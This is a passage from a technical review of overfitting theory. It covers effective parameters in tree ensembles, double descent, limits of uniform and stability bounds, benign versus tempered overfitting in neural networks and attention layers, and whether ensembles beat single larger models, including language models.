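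Boosting rounds, by contrast, usually raise p_eff. Suppose the learning rate is 0.85 and the first tree puts x in a leaf with training points A and B. Each label then has weight 0.425, and the squared weights add up to 0.36. If the second tree puts x in a leaf with A alone, it adds 0.85 times A's residual, which is A's label minus 0.425 times the sum of both labels. The weights become 0.91 for A and 0.06 for B, and their squares add up to 0.84. The model now smooths less, and its prediction at x depends mostly on A's noisy label.

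Curth and colleagues calculated p_eff for models that distinguish the digit zero from other digits. At new inputs, p_eff rose as single trees grew or boosting continued, and fell once the researchers began averaging models. When they plotted test error against p_eff, the points from the second descent moved back to the left, and the curves had the familiar U shape. Results were similar on photographs of house numbers and everyday objects.

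The measure also helped to choose among boosted models that fitted the training data almost exactly but differed in tree size and learning rate. The model with the lowest p_eff at the test inputs, which can be calculated without test labels, had the lowest test error. It was about as accurate as the best model that did not interpolate, which was chosen using the test labels.

However, p_eff is closely related to the error it is meant to explain. If the weights did not depend on the labels, the average variance of the predictions would be exactly σ²p_eff/n. A plot of test error against p_eff then compares the error with one of its own components, so a U shape is unsurprising. Models with the same p_eff can also have different errors. In the simple model above, one tree with 100 leaves and an average of 19 fully grown trees both have a variance of 0.1σ², and so about 100 effective parameters.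 Their excess errors are 0.30σ² and 0.12σ², respectively, because the fully grown trees have less bias.

### Forests with a fixed number of trees

Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, also object to counting all the leaves. They cite a margin bound like AdaBoost's, but with a complexity term of 4/θ times the average Rademacher complexity of the trees, where θ is again the margin threshold. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the complexity term uses an average, adding more trees of the same size doesn't increase it.

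They trained forests of 256 trees on five public data sets with 14,980 to 45,211 examples, and doubled the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 up to 16,384. The forest's test error fell and did not rise again on four data sets, but rose slightly on the fifth, census data about income. A single tree's test error followed the classical U shape on every data set except the EEG recordings, where it never rose but was much higher than the forest's.

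Buschjäger and Morik kept the number of trees fixed, and their results show that a forest has no second descent as its trees grow. Curth and colleagues found the same. This doesn't contradict the measurements of Belkin and colleagues, in which the second descent came from adding trees.

Average complexity also predicted test error poorly. Buschjäger and Morik estimate a tree's complexity as √(2k ln(k + d)/n) for k nodes, d inputs and n examples. With 1,000 nodes, 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, this is 1.18, which is above the maximum of 1, so the bound rules nothing out. On four of the five data sets, the trees in the forest were more complex than the single tree, yet the forest predicted better.

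In a further experiment, they trained an overfitted tree, used it to label ten slightly perturbed copies of the training data, and fitted a forest to the enlarged data set. This forest had the highest estimated complexity of all their models but did not overfit. A single tree trained in the same way on labels from a good forest had the lowest estimated complexity but did overfit. They conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the capacity of the model class.

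### Double descent without a switch

Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, finds that boosting can show double descent when only one setting changes, a possibility that Curth and colleagues' objection does not rule out. Boosting software speeds up training by testing only a limited set of thresholds for each input. Kanoh increased the number of thresholds while keeping the tree depth, learning rate and number of rounds fixed.

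More thresholds allow more possible leaves. Each possible leaf is a feature that equals 1 inside the leaf and 0 outside, so the boosted model is a linear model whose list of features grows as the grid gets finer. With eight inputs, trees of depth two and M thresholds in total, the number of independent features is at most about

1 + M + 28(M/8)².

This reaches 1,000 at M = 47, or about six thresholds per input. On California house prices with 1,000 training examples, test error peaked near that point and then fell.

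The peak moved as this account predicts. It came at smaller M with deeper trees, which combine more thresholds, and at larger M with larger training sets. Scrambling some labels made the peak higher but left it in roughly the same place. All three boosting programs Kanoh tested showed a peak, while the error of a random forest fell steadily. Kanoh attributes the difference to how the methods use the labels. A forest only averages them, while boosting keeps correcting its residuals, so it eventually fits the noise even through combinations of features that barely vary in the training data, which requires large coefficients.

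The pattern held on all 18 data sets in a wider test. With CatBoost's default settings, the median rise in error to the peak was 0.40 and the median fall after it was 0.46, in units where always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1. But these models ran for up to a million rounds, and no clear peak was visible early in training, so users who stop early would probably not see one.

Kanoh's result therefore shows that double descent in boosting does not always come from switching to averaging, but it does not undermine Curth and colleagues' analysis of the 2018 experiments. Kanoh's curves might also become U-shaped when plotted against their measure, p_eff, because p_eff can fall when a model gains features, as it does in linear regression.

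The original experiments still establish that averages of interpolating trees can predict better than single trees of any size, so a perfect fit is no reason to reject an ensemble. No one in this dispute has challenged those measurements, but they don't show that extra parameters help wherever the analyst adds them. Belkin and colleagues also point out that larger models are easier to optimize, but their evidence for this concerns gradient methods. The forest experiment doesn't test that claim, because the algorithm grows every tree separately.

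### Why uniform bounds cannot certify an interpolator

Even if no count of leaves or trees predicts an ensemble's error, classical theory might still bound it. The usual approach is to bound the generalization gap, the test error minus the training error. Under a uniform convergence bound, with high probability, the gap is at most ε in size for every model in the class at once. A small training error then guarantees a small test error, whichever model the algorithm selects.

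Suppose 15% of labels are wrong at random. An interpolating classifier then has zero training error and at least 15% test error, so the gap between them is at least 15%. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no valid bound on this gap can be smaller than the noise level, however much data there is. Margin bounds have the same limitation. If every training margin exceeds θ, the complexity term alone must be at least 15%.

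For a flexible class, the uniform bound is much worse than that. A tree can enclose each training point in a tiny box that predicts its training label, and predict the less likely label everywhere else. It then has zero training error and a test error of almost 85%. The bound has to hold for every classifier in the class, so if the class contains such trees, ε must be at least about 85%, even if the algorithm always returns a forest with a test error of 16%.

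Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that benign interpolation cannot conflict with the theorems of classical learning theory, because their conditions don't hold in those cases. The central theorem states that a class has uniform convergence for every possible data distribution if and only if its capacity is finite. A class without that guarantee can still predict well on particular distributions. Benign interpolation does contradict the textbook inference that a perfect fit leads to poor prediction, but the theorems never supported that inference.

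Sterkenburg and colleagues mainly criticize the newer explanations, which rely on a preference for smooth individual functions. They know of no theorem for this preference comparable to the classical ones, which connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to its generalization gap. Whether a single function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. They argue that calling this preference Occam's razor hides a substantive assumption about the data. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does connect a small norm to good prediction in linear regression, but only when the variances of the features follow a suitable pattern. It therefore supports the view that the preference works because of the data, not because simplicity helps in general.

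### Replacing one example

Stability arguments bound the generalization gap through the learning algorithm rather than the whole function class. An algorithm is uniformly stable at level β if replacing one training example changes the loss at any test point by at most β. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most β.

β cannot be small when a model interpolates noisy labels. Suppose the truth is 2 everywhere and one training label is 3. Replacing that example lowers an interpolating forest's prediction at the old input from 3 to about 2, which raises its squared error on the old label from 0 to about 1. For independent examples, the expected gap between test and training error equals the expected rise in loss at the replaced example. An interpolator's loss on that example starts at zero, so the expected rise equals its expected test error, which is at least the noise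 level. The forest's predictions at most other inputs may still hardly change.

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, follows this sensitivity through training. Let Δ_t be the distance after t steps between the predictions of two models trained on data sets that differ in one example. If

Δ_{t+1} ≤ a_tΔ_t + b_t,

then a_t measures how much a step magnifies the existing difference, and b_t is the new difference it adds. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives an upper bound on the final distance, which Katende calls a certificate. With b_t = 0.01 at every step, the certificate never exceeds 0.1 if a_t = 0.9, but reaches 11.6 after 50 steps if a_t = 1.1.

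A small certificate guarantees a small expected gap, but Katende argues that the converse fails for the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. Replacing an example can substantially change the interpolator's predictions along directions that contribute little to the average test error. The certificate then stays large even though the model predicts well, which limits what stability can explain.

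The accompanying experiments don't test that limit, because the models don't interpolate. The experiments use 256 examples, 512 features and noise with a variance of 0.0625. With the smallest step size, the training error was 0.0648, close to the noise variance. Raising the step size eightfold increased the certificate eightfold but changed the test error only from 0.06044 to 0.06045. Shuffling the training labels also made almost no difference to the test error, which suggests that the models had learned very little from the labels.

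The successful proofs for interpolators, such as those for minimum-norm regression and median forests, each bound the test error of one algorithm directly, under stated assumptions about the data, rather than showing that the gap is small.

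## When do neural networks that fit noisy labels still predict well?

Much of the research on benign overfitting began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard neural networks on images with randomly assigned labels. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time.

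### Networks that fit random labels

These are the results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| 3 hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
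| 1 hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Without retuning for the task, a larger version of Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could fit random labels even when every image was pure noise.

The same network can therefore memorize arbitrary labels and also predict well when trained on real ones, so its capacity cannot explain the good predictions. Explicit regularization explains only a little more. Adding both weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.8% to 89.1%.

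But neither column of test accuracies measures benign overfitting, because the true labels contain little noise and the random ones contain no signal. In a more relevant test, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to only some of the images. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks still learned from the correct labels, but the wrong ones made their predictions worse. The experiment did not show which data or training methods would prevent this.

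### A proved case: noisy clusters in high dimensions

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, prove that it can disappear for a network with one hidden layer. In their data, each example has a true label ỹ, equal to +1 or −1, and an input

x = ỹμ + z.

The signal vector μ is the same for all examples, and z is d-dimensional noise drawn separately for each example. The recorded label y is wrong with probability η. Gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf(x))), where f(x) is the network's output. The output weights stay fixed, and each neuron's activation function has a positive slope everywhere.

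The theorem requires η to be below a constant and ‖μ‖² to be at least a multiple of ln n, where n is the number of training examples. The dimension d must be at least a multiple of both n‖μ‖² and n² ln n. With high probability, the network then fits every training label, and its test error is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where C is a constant. If the label flips are random, no classifier can have an error below η, so the overfitting is benign when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d.

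A simplified case with a single linear neuron shows why. Take n = 100, d = 100,000 and ‖μ‖² = 100, let each coordinate of the noise have variance 1, and suppose that ten of the labels are wrong. The first gradient step from zero gives every example equal weight, so the score of an input x is proportional to the sum of yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ over the training examples. For inputs whose true label is +1, the score has these parts:

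| Part of the score | New input | Training input wrongly labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: 90 correct labels minus 10 wrong ones, times 100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| The input's own noise | 0 | −100,000 |
| Noise from other examples | about ±3,300 | about ±3,300 |

The dot product of two independent noise vectors has a magnitude of about √100,000 ≈ 316, over three times the signal's contribution of 100 from one example. But the noise terms have random signs, so 100 of them add up to only about √100 × 316 ≈ 3,200, while the signal terms from correctly labelled examples all have the same sign. The score of a new input is therefore positive about 99.3% of the time.

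For the wrongly labelled training input, the dot product of its noise with itself is about 100,000. This outweighs everything else, so the classifier returns the wrong label, as an exact fit requires. Other inputs are almost unaffected because their noise is nearly orthogonal to the memorized noise.

Later steps are harder to analyse because gradient descent gives more weight to examples with larger losses. The ten wrong labels could eventually dominate, as flipped labels can in convex boosting. Frei and colleagues rule this out by proving that the weights of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a step that fits one example changes that example's score a lot and the other scores very little, so no example keeps a disproportionately large loss. The correct labels therefore outweigh the wrong ones at every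 step, provided the wrong ones are few enough.

The theorem holds for any number of neurons, even one. The extra parameters that let the network fit the noisy labels exactly come from the input dimension, so the result isn't evidence that wider networks predict better. The theorem also covers only data for which the best boundary is linear.

### Attention layers

The same mechanism can work in an attention layer, the main building block of the transformers behind large language models. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and averages them with weights that depend on the tokens. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang et al., 2024) studies inputs in which one token contains the signal and the others are noise. The signal is one of two orthogonal vectors of length ρ, depending on the true label, and each noise token has length about √d.

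Two steps of gradient descent can provably be enough for an attention layer to fit all the labels, including a small share of flipped ones, with a test error close to the flip rate. On a wrongly labelled example, the layer puts most of its attention on the noise tokens, which identify that example. On correctly labelled examples, it gives the signal enough attention to learn it. With two tokens and the weakest signal for which the result is proved, the noise token in a wrongly labelled example gets at least 97% of the attention.

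The ratio ρ/√d has to be at least of order 1/√n. A rough calculation explains this threshold. Fitting all n labels through their noise tokens requires the layer's output vector to have a squared length of about n/d, because each of the nearly orthogonal noise vectors adds 1/d. Reading the correct labels from the signal requires a squared length of 2/ρ². If ρ² is well below 2d/n, memorizing all the labels therefore takes a shorter vector than learning the signal. Magen and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm exact fit predicts poorly below a threshold of this order.

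Their theorem, like the one for two-layer networks, requires d to be at least of order n² ln n. They also object to using the term "benign overfitting" when the data have no wrong labels, as a parallel analysis of vision transformers by Jiang and co-workers does. A network can fit such data perfectly without fitting any label noise.

### The role of input dimension

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, isolate the effect of dimension by making the true label always +1 and setting a share η of the training labels to −1. Their networks have one hidden layer with the ReLU activation, max(0, z). When such a network can fit the labels, training on the logistic loss moves it towards solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the size of the weights while fitting every label by a fixed margin.

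With one input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overfitting is tempered. Suppose a point labelled −1 lies between two points labelled +1. If training reaches a local minimum of the weights' length, the output runs in a straight line from −1 at the wrong point to +1 at each neighbour. It crosses zero halfway, so the network is wrong over half of the gap on either side. With η = 10%, about 8% of the training points are wrongly labelled with correctly labelled neighbours, and they make the network wrong on about 8% of the interval. More data narrows the gaps but adds proportionally more of them, so the error doesn't shrink. Kornowski and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to η at any such minimum, whatever the number of neurons.

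Overfitting becomes benign when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere whose dimension is at least of order n²(ln n)². The proof requires η to be small and the length of the weight vector to be close to the smallest possible. The network can use its biases, which are constant offsets in its neurons, to predict +1 everywhere, and then needs large weights only to fit the exceptions. With 500 examples and 5% noise, it needs them for 25 exceptions instead of the 475 points labelled +1. Without biases, a network with two neurons that fits even one negative label is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

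Their experiments cover the range between these extremes. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples, with noise rates η from 5% to 50%. As the dimension rose relative to the number of examples, the error on clean labels fell gradually from nearly proportional to η to nearly zero, except when η was close to 50%. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made almost no difference.

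### Can a network overfit benignly with few inputs?

Haas and colleagues, whose kernel results showed that benign fits in a fixed dimension must be spiky, also apply this idea to networks. They prove that infinitely wide ReLU networks that behave like kernel methods do not overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. Their remedy is to add a tiny, fast oscillation to the activation function. In one experiment they used

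ReLU(x) + 0.014 sin(100x + π/4)

in a network with 20,000 hidden neurons and trained it on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly and predicted badly, while the modified network fitted them with narrow spikes and had close to the best possible test error. The oscillations of the many neurons reinforce one another at the training points and cancel in between. When Haas and colleagues removed the oscillation after training, the remaining ReLU part followed the true function without the spikes.

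The strongest recent theorem applies to networks with the standard ReLU but with modified starting weights. In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) study inputs spread evenly over a sphere of any fixed dimension, with bounded noisy labels. A few neurons start with ordinary random weights, and each of the others starts with weights that make it respond only to inputs in a tiny cap of the sphere. As the number of training examples grows, both the training error and the excess error approach zero, and they stay small however long training continues.

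The ordinary neurons learn approximately what ridge regression would, and the local ones add spikes that fit the remaining error at the training points. The spikes add little error to new predictions because the caps they occupy are far smaller than the gaps between training points. In a simulation on a sphere in three-dimensional space with 250 examples, the caps had a radius of 0.00025, while an example's nearest neighbour was typically about 0.1 away. The average excess error fell from 0.143σ² with 250 examples to 0.0055σ² with 4,000, where σ² is the noise variance. The simulation used the idealized kernel version of training, not a network of finite width.

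For this sphere, the number of neurons that the proof requires grows roughly like n¹⁰, which for 100 examples is 10²⁰ before constants and logarithms. Training time grows roughly like n³, and the smaller caps that make overfitting benign also make training longer. These bounds are sufficient, but Park and colleagues leave open how far they could be reduced and whether local neurons can develop during training from a standard initialization.

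All these proofs depend on how training starts or which solution it approaches. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove this dependence by drawing a network at random from all the deep ReLU networks of a given size that fit the training data. The drawn network predicts well if a much smaller network can represent the true function and there is enough noiseless data. The large network can represent the small one in a vast number of slightly different ways, so most of its exact fits resemble the true function.

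With label noise, the guarantee is much weaker. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, then, ignoring logarithms, the probability of a clearly wrong prediction is at most of order Wε, where W is the network's width. Madhow and Wang call this a tempered type of rate. For a width of 100 and 5% corruption, Wε is 5, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only for very low noise or narrow networks. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't rule out benign overfitting.

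### What trained networks do

Real image data have far fewer dimensions than the high-dimensional theorems assume. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. If the dimension had to be of order n² ln n, each image would need about 27 billion numbers, before multiplying by a constant.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Flipping more labels raised the test error, and enlarging the training set did not remove this effect. The error seemed to level off above the lowest achievable error, a pattern called tempered overfitting. They also trained a smaller network on inputs spread over a sphere in ten dimensions, where every true label was +1. With 300 to 360,000 training examples, its error on clean labels was almost proportional to the noise rate. The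 one-nearest-neighbour rule follows the same pattern. In a simulation by Wyner and colleagues with two input variables and 20% label noise, its predictions differed from the best rule's on 21% of new inputs.

Stopping training early avoids much of the harm from fitting noisy labels. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 10% and 60% of the labels flipped. The network predicted worse after fitting all the labels than it had partway through training, and the difference was larger at higher noise rates. Mallinar and colleagues found that early-stopped networks behave benignly, meaning that their test error approaches the best achievable, but these networks do not interpolate the training data.

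### Do large language models interpolate?

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. This task is noisy because many contexts have several reasonable continuations. To interpolate its training text, a model would have to give almost all the probability at every position to the token that came next.

Large language models in 2026 train on much of their text only once or a few times, which is usually too little for that. During a first pass over new text, the model predicts each batch before it learns from it, so its average loss on these batches estimates its loss on new text of the same kind, and there is no gap between training and test error to explain. In the closest of the experiments above, Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with noisy labels. After a single pass over the data, the overfitting was benign by their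 definition, which doesn't require interpolation. When they trained the same network until it interpolated, the overfitting was tempered.

A model with many parameters doesn't necessarily interpolate its training data. For example, one with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has one parameter for every 100 tokens, so it is not overparameterized relative to its training examples.

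The scoring rule also matters, because overfitting that is benign for classification can be catastrophic for log loss. The theorems for two-layer networks and attention bound the share of wrong classifications, but researchers usually score language models by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both training and test data, and the network gives new inputs an average score of 20 in favour of the true label. Its logistic loss is then at least 0.1 × 20 = 2, whereas the best possible is 0.33. As Frei and colleagues' network trains towards zero training loss, its scores and this test loss grow without limit, even though its classification error stays near the optimum.

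Language models memorize some passages, especially ones that recur often in the training data, such as famous quotations and standard software licences. A memorized passage can work like a spike, with little harm to other predictions, if the model reproduces it only after nearly the same preceding words. But reproducing some passages does not mean that a model has fitted the whole training set.

Interpolation is more likely in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, repeated many times. If some of those examples have wrong labels, the experiments on image networks suggest that training to an exact fit would usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

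## Is an ensemble of large models better than one larger model?

A decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data exactly, so adding parameters beyond that point means adding more trees. A neural network can keep growing after it fits the data, so extra parameters can be used either to train several networks and average their predictions or to train a single larger one.

The usual way to average networks is a deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of its members. Every member trains on the whole training set, and the members differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the computation required grows in proportion to the number of members. In early experiments, five members clearly improved on one network, and more than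 ten added little.

An ensemble has more parameters and takes more compute to train than any one of its members, so outperforming a single member is not a demanding test. A comparison at equal parameter count might compare four networks of 10 million parameters each with one network of 40 million. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples processed, so the ensemble and the larger network also take about the same compute to train if every network makes the same number of passes over the data.

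### Averaging random features or adding more

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random-feature regression. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose neurons keep their random starting weights, so training changes only the output weights. Each ensemble member has D neurons and uses the minimum-norm interpolator. All members train on the same N examples, and D is greater than N.

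Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide network. The neurons' outputs at a new input can be split into two parts. The first is the best linear prediction from their outputs at the training inputs. Since every member fits the labels exactly, this part contributes the same amount to each member's prediction, equal to the infinitely wide network's prediction. The remainder differs between members, and the theorem assumes that its contribution averages to zero.

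With Gaussian features, the average prediction of an infinite ensemble of overparameterized networks equals the prediction of one infinitely wide network. Dern and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with two weaker conditions. The neurons' outputs must not have very heavy tails, and any N or more neurons must be able to fit arbitrary labels on the N training inputs. Under these conditions, however, the equality can fail when the ensemble members have finite width. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1, and two equally common kinds of neuron. One kind outputs 1 at the training input and 0 at a new input, and the other outputs 2 at both. The infinitely wide network predicts 0.8 at the new input. Members with two neurons predict 0, 0.8 or 1, and their average prediction is 0.65. The average rises to 0.78 with ten neurons per member and 0.798 with 100.

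The equivalence is therefore approximate in general but can be very close when the members are wide. Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 ReLU models with 200 neurons each, all fitted to the same six points, and saw no difference between the average and the infinitely wide model. They also show that adding a small ridge penalty changes the gap by at most a constant times the penalty.

Gaussian features allow an exact comparison for a finite budget. If each member has D neurons and is trained on N examples, the variance between members at a given input is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). Averaging M members divides this variance by M, while one model with all MD neurons has a variance proportional to 1/(MD − N − 1), which is always smaller. With 12 training examples and four members of 200 neurons, the ensemble's variance is only 5% higher than the single model's. With four members of 15 neurons,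 the ensemble's variance is almost six times as high, because each member is close to the interpolation threshold.

Dern and colleagues report that *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) also finds little advantage for ensembles when the ridge penalty is tuned. In their own test on California house prices, ensembles of ordinary trained networks had about the same error as single networks with the same number of parameters.

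### What disagreement between members measures

In the random-feature model, if the average of the ensemble members' predictions equals the infinitely wide model's prediction, their variance is the expected squared change in a member's prediction when it becomes infinitely wide. With six training examples and Gaussian features, going from 200 to 2,000 neurons cuts this variance by a factor of ten, although the amount of data is the same. Many users treat disagreement between members as a sign that the ensemble has seen too little data near an input, but in this model it measures the effect of the members' finite width.

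With Gaussian features, the ensemble's variance is linked to uncertainty because it is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for unknown functions. With ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances could differ substantially across inputs.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar pattern in trained networks in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide on the CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble and the wide network both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of about 0.084. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 across images, so averaging and widening mostly helped on the same images. But the wide network had around four times as many parameters as the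 whole ensemble, because making every layer four times as wide multiplies the number of weights by about 16.

Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles on unfamiliar images from other sources. The ensemble members disagreed more on these images than on familiar ones, but hardly more when the comparison was limited to images on which individual members were equally unsure. Ensembles also lost as much accuracy on the unfamiliar images as single networks that were equally accurate on familiar ones.

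Disagreement can be a poor guide to errors even in simulations. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026), a reviewer can check only 10% of an ensemble's decisions. Ranking the decisions by disagreement alone lowered the share of errors found by 13 to 65 percentage points, compared with ranking them by the entropy of the average prediction. This entropy is high when the averaged probabilities are spread over several classes.

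### The disagreement-to-error ratio

For classification by majority vote, the benefit of an ensemble depends on how much its members disagree relative to how often they are wrong. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, divide the probability that two random members disagree by the average member's error rate. They compare this ratio with the improvement rate, the share of the average member's error that voting removes. With two classes, they prove that

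ratio − 1 ≤ improvement rate ≤ ratio.

Suppose the average member is wrong on 10% of inputs. If two members disagree on 4% of inputs, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.4, and voting can lower the error to 6% at best. If they disagree on 15%, the ratio is 1.5, and voting lowers the error to 5% or less.

The theorem assumes that the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that inputs that a minority of a given size gets wrong are at least as common as inputs that only a minority of that size gets right. Theisen and colleagues proved that voting in a competent ensemble never does worse than the average member, and found that all the ensembles they checked were competent.

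They measured the ratio for several kinds of model:

| Ensemble | Disagreement-to-error ratio |
|---|---|
| Random-feature classifiers, bagged | Peaks at the interpolation threshold, then falls below 1 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 5 members | Below 1 only when the members interpolate |
| BERT language models fine-tuned on 7 tasks, 25 members | Below 1 on every task |
| Networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, not interpolating | Above 1 |
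| Random forests, 100 trees | Rises until the trees interpolate, then stays constant |

Averaging still improves the forests when every tree fits its own resample exactly, so interpolation alone does not make averaging useless. The benefit shrinks when members have much more capacity than an exact fit requires, but trees never reach that stage.

The improvement rate compares an ensemble with its average member, so a low rate means that voting among large networks improves little on a single one. The rate does not measure whether a still larger network would improve more.

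### Subsampling as a ridge penalty

Members can also differ because they are trained on different parts of the data. *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk, 2019) averages linear regressions that each use a random subset of the features. Each regression uses fewer features than there are training examples, so none interpolates. In the paper's analysis, the features are independent and standard normal, and the numbers of examples and features are both large.

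LeJeune and colleagues prove that if each member uses the best share of the features, the average of infinitely many members has the same error as ridge regression with the best penalty. Their formulas give the following excess errors for p = n, with a signal and a noise variance of 1:

| Method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| One least-squares fit to all features | Infinite |
| Predicting zero | 1 |
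| One fit to 38% of the features | 1.62 |
| Average of 10 such fits | 0.72 |
| Average of infinitely many such fits | 0.62 |
| Ridge regression with the best penalty | 0.62 |

Using fewer features moves each member away from the peak at p = n. Each feature is missing from 62% of the members, where its coefficient is zero, so averaging shrinks the coefficients much as a ridge penalty would. A single member is still worse than predicting zero, and the gain comes from averaging many members.

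Subsampling the examples also reduces variance, even though it can make the members interpolate. If p = n and each member fits all the features to a random half of the examples, LeJeune and colleagues' formulas give a variance of σ² for one member and σ²/3 for the average of infinitely many, while a single model fit to the full data has infinite variance. However, subsampling increases bias because each member is fit to only half of the data.

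*Bagging in overparameterized learning* (Patil, Du and Kuchibhotla, 2022) analyses this second kind of subsampling for minimum-norm regression with correlated features. It proves that the best subsample size is always smaller than the number of features, even when the full data set has more observations than features. The best ensemble members therefore interpolate their own subsamples, but their average need not interpolate the full data. Bagging improves predictions most near the interpolation threshold. Choosing the subsample size by cross-validation removes the error peak there, so more data no longer makes the predictions worse. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) extends the link with ridge regression to more settings.

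These ensembles improve greatly on an unpenalized fit near the peak, but in LeJeune and colleagues' setting a single ridge regression does just as well. The results also don't directly apply to deep ensembles. Dern and colleagues cite several experiments in which bagging made neural-network ensembles worse.

### Language models on limited text

Recent tests on language models give ensembles a stronger case, at least when text is scarce and the models must train on it repeatedly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used 200 million tokens of web text and tuned the weight decay, the number of passes and the learning rate for each model size. They then fitted curves to the log loss on new text and extrapolated them:

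| What grows without limit | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
| The same, with members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number and the size of members | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. But ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than single models, so the members had to be large enough for ensembling to be the better choice. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) had reported a similar threshold, finding that splitting one wide network into several thinner ones helped only when the total budget was large enough.

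Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited compute and did not equalize it in their comparisons. The tuned 300-million-parameter models made 16 passes over the text and the 600-million-parameter model made eight, so training two of the smaller models took about twice as much compute as training the larger one.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) compares ensembles with single larger models at equal training compute. With 100 million tokens and a budget of 40 passes over them, an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model with twice the width and four times as many parameters as each member. The ensemble therefore gave the correct next token about 17% more probability, as a geometric average. Across other model sizes, four-member ensembles had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than the larger model.

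Yang and colleagues used the best checkpoint of every model, so the larger model's result could come from before it overfitted. But they trained without weight decay, and Kim and colleagues found that large models trained on repeated text need up to 30 times the usual amount. Better regularization might therefore have narrowed the gap, but it probably would not have closed it, because ensembles in Kim and colleagues' experiments still outperformed single models with tuned weight decay.

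*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a less favourable result for pairs and triples of models, including publicly released ones. At equal parameter count or equal training compute, most ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model, though the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

A possible explanation for the trend is that the benefit of averaging shrinks more slowly than the benefit of further growth as models get larger. In the Pythia family of models, the part of the loss that a better model could remove falls with size N roughly as N^(−0.191), and the gain from averaging falls as N^(−0.138). A tenfold increase in size cuts the benefit of further growth by 36% and the benefit of averaging by 27%. If both power laws continue to hold, ensembles will eventually outperform single larger models, but the benefit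 of averaging relative to that of growth rises by only about 13% for each tenfold increase. On specialized data such as chess games and chemical formulas, where ensemble members disagree more, some ensembles already did better than the larger model.

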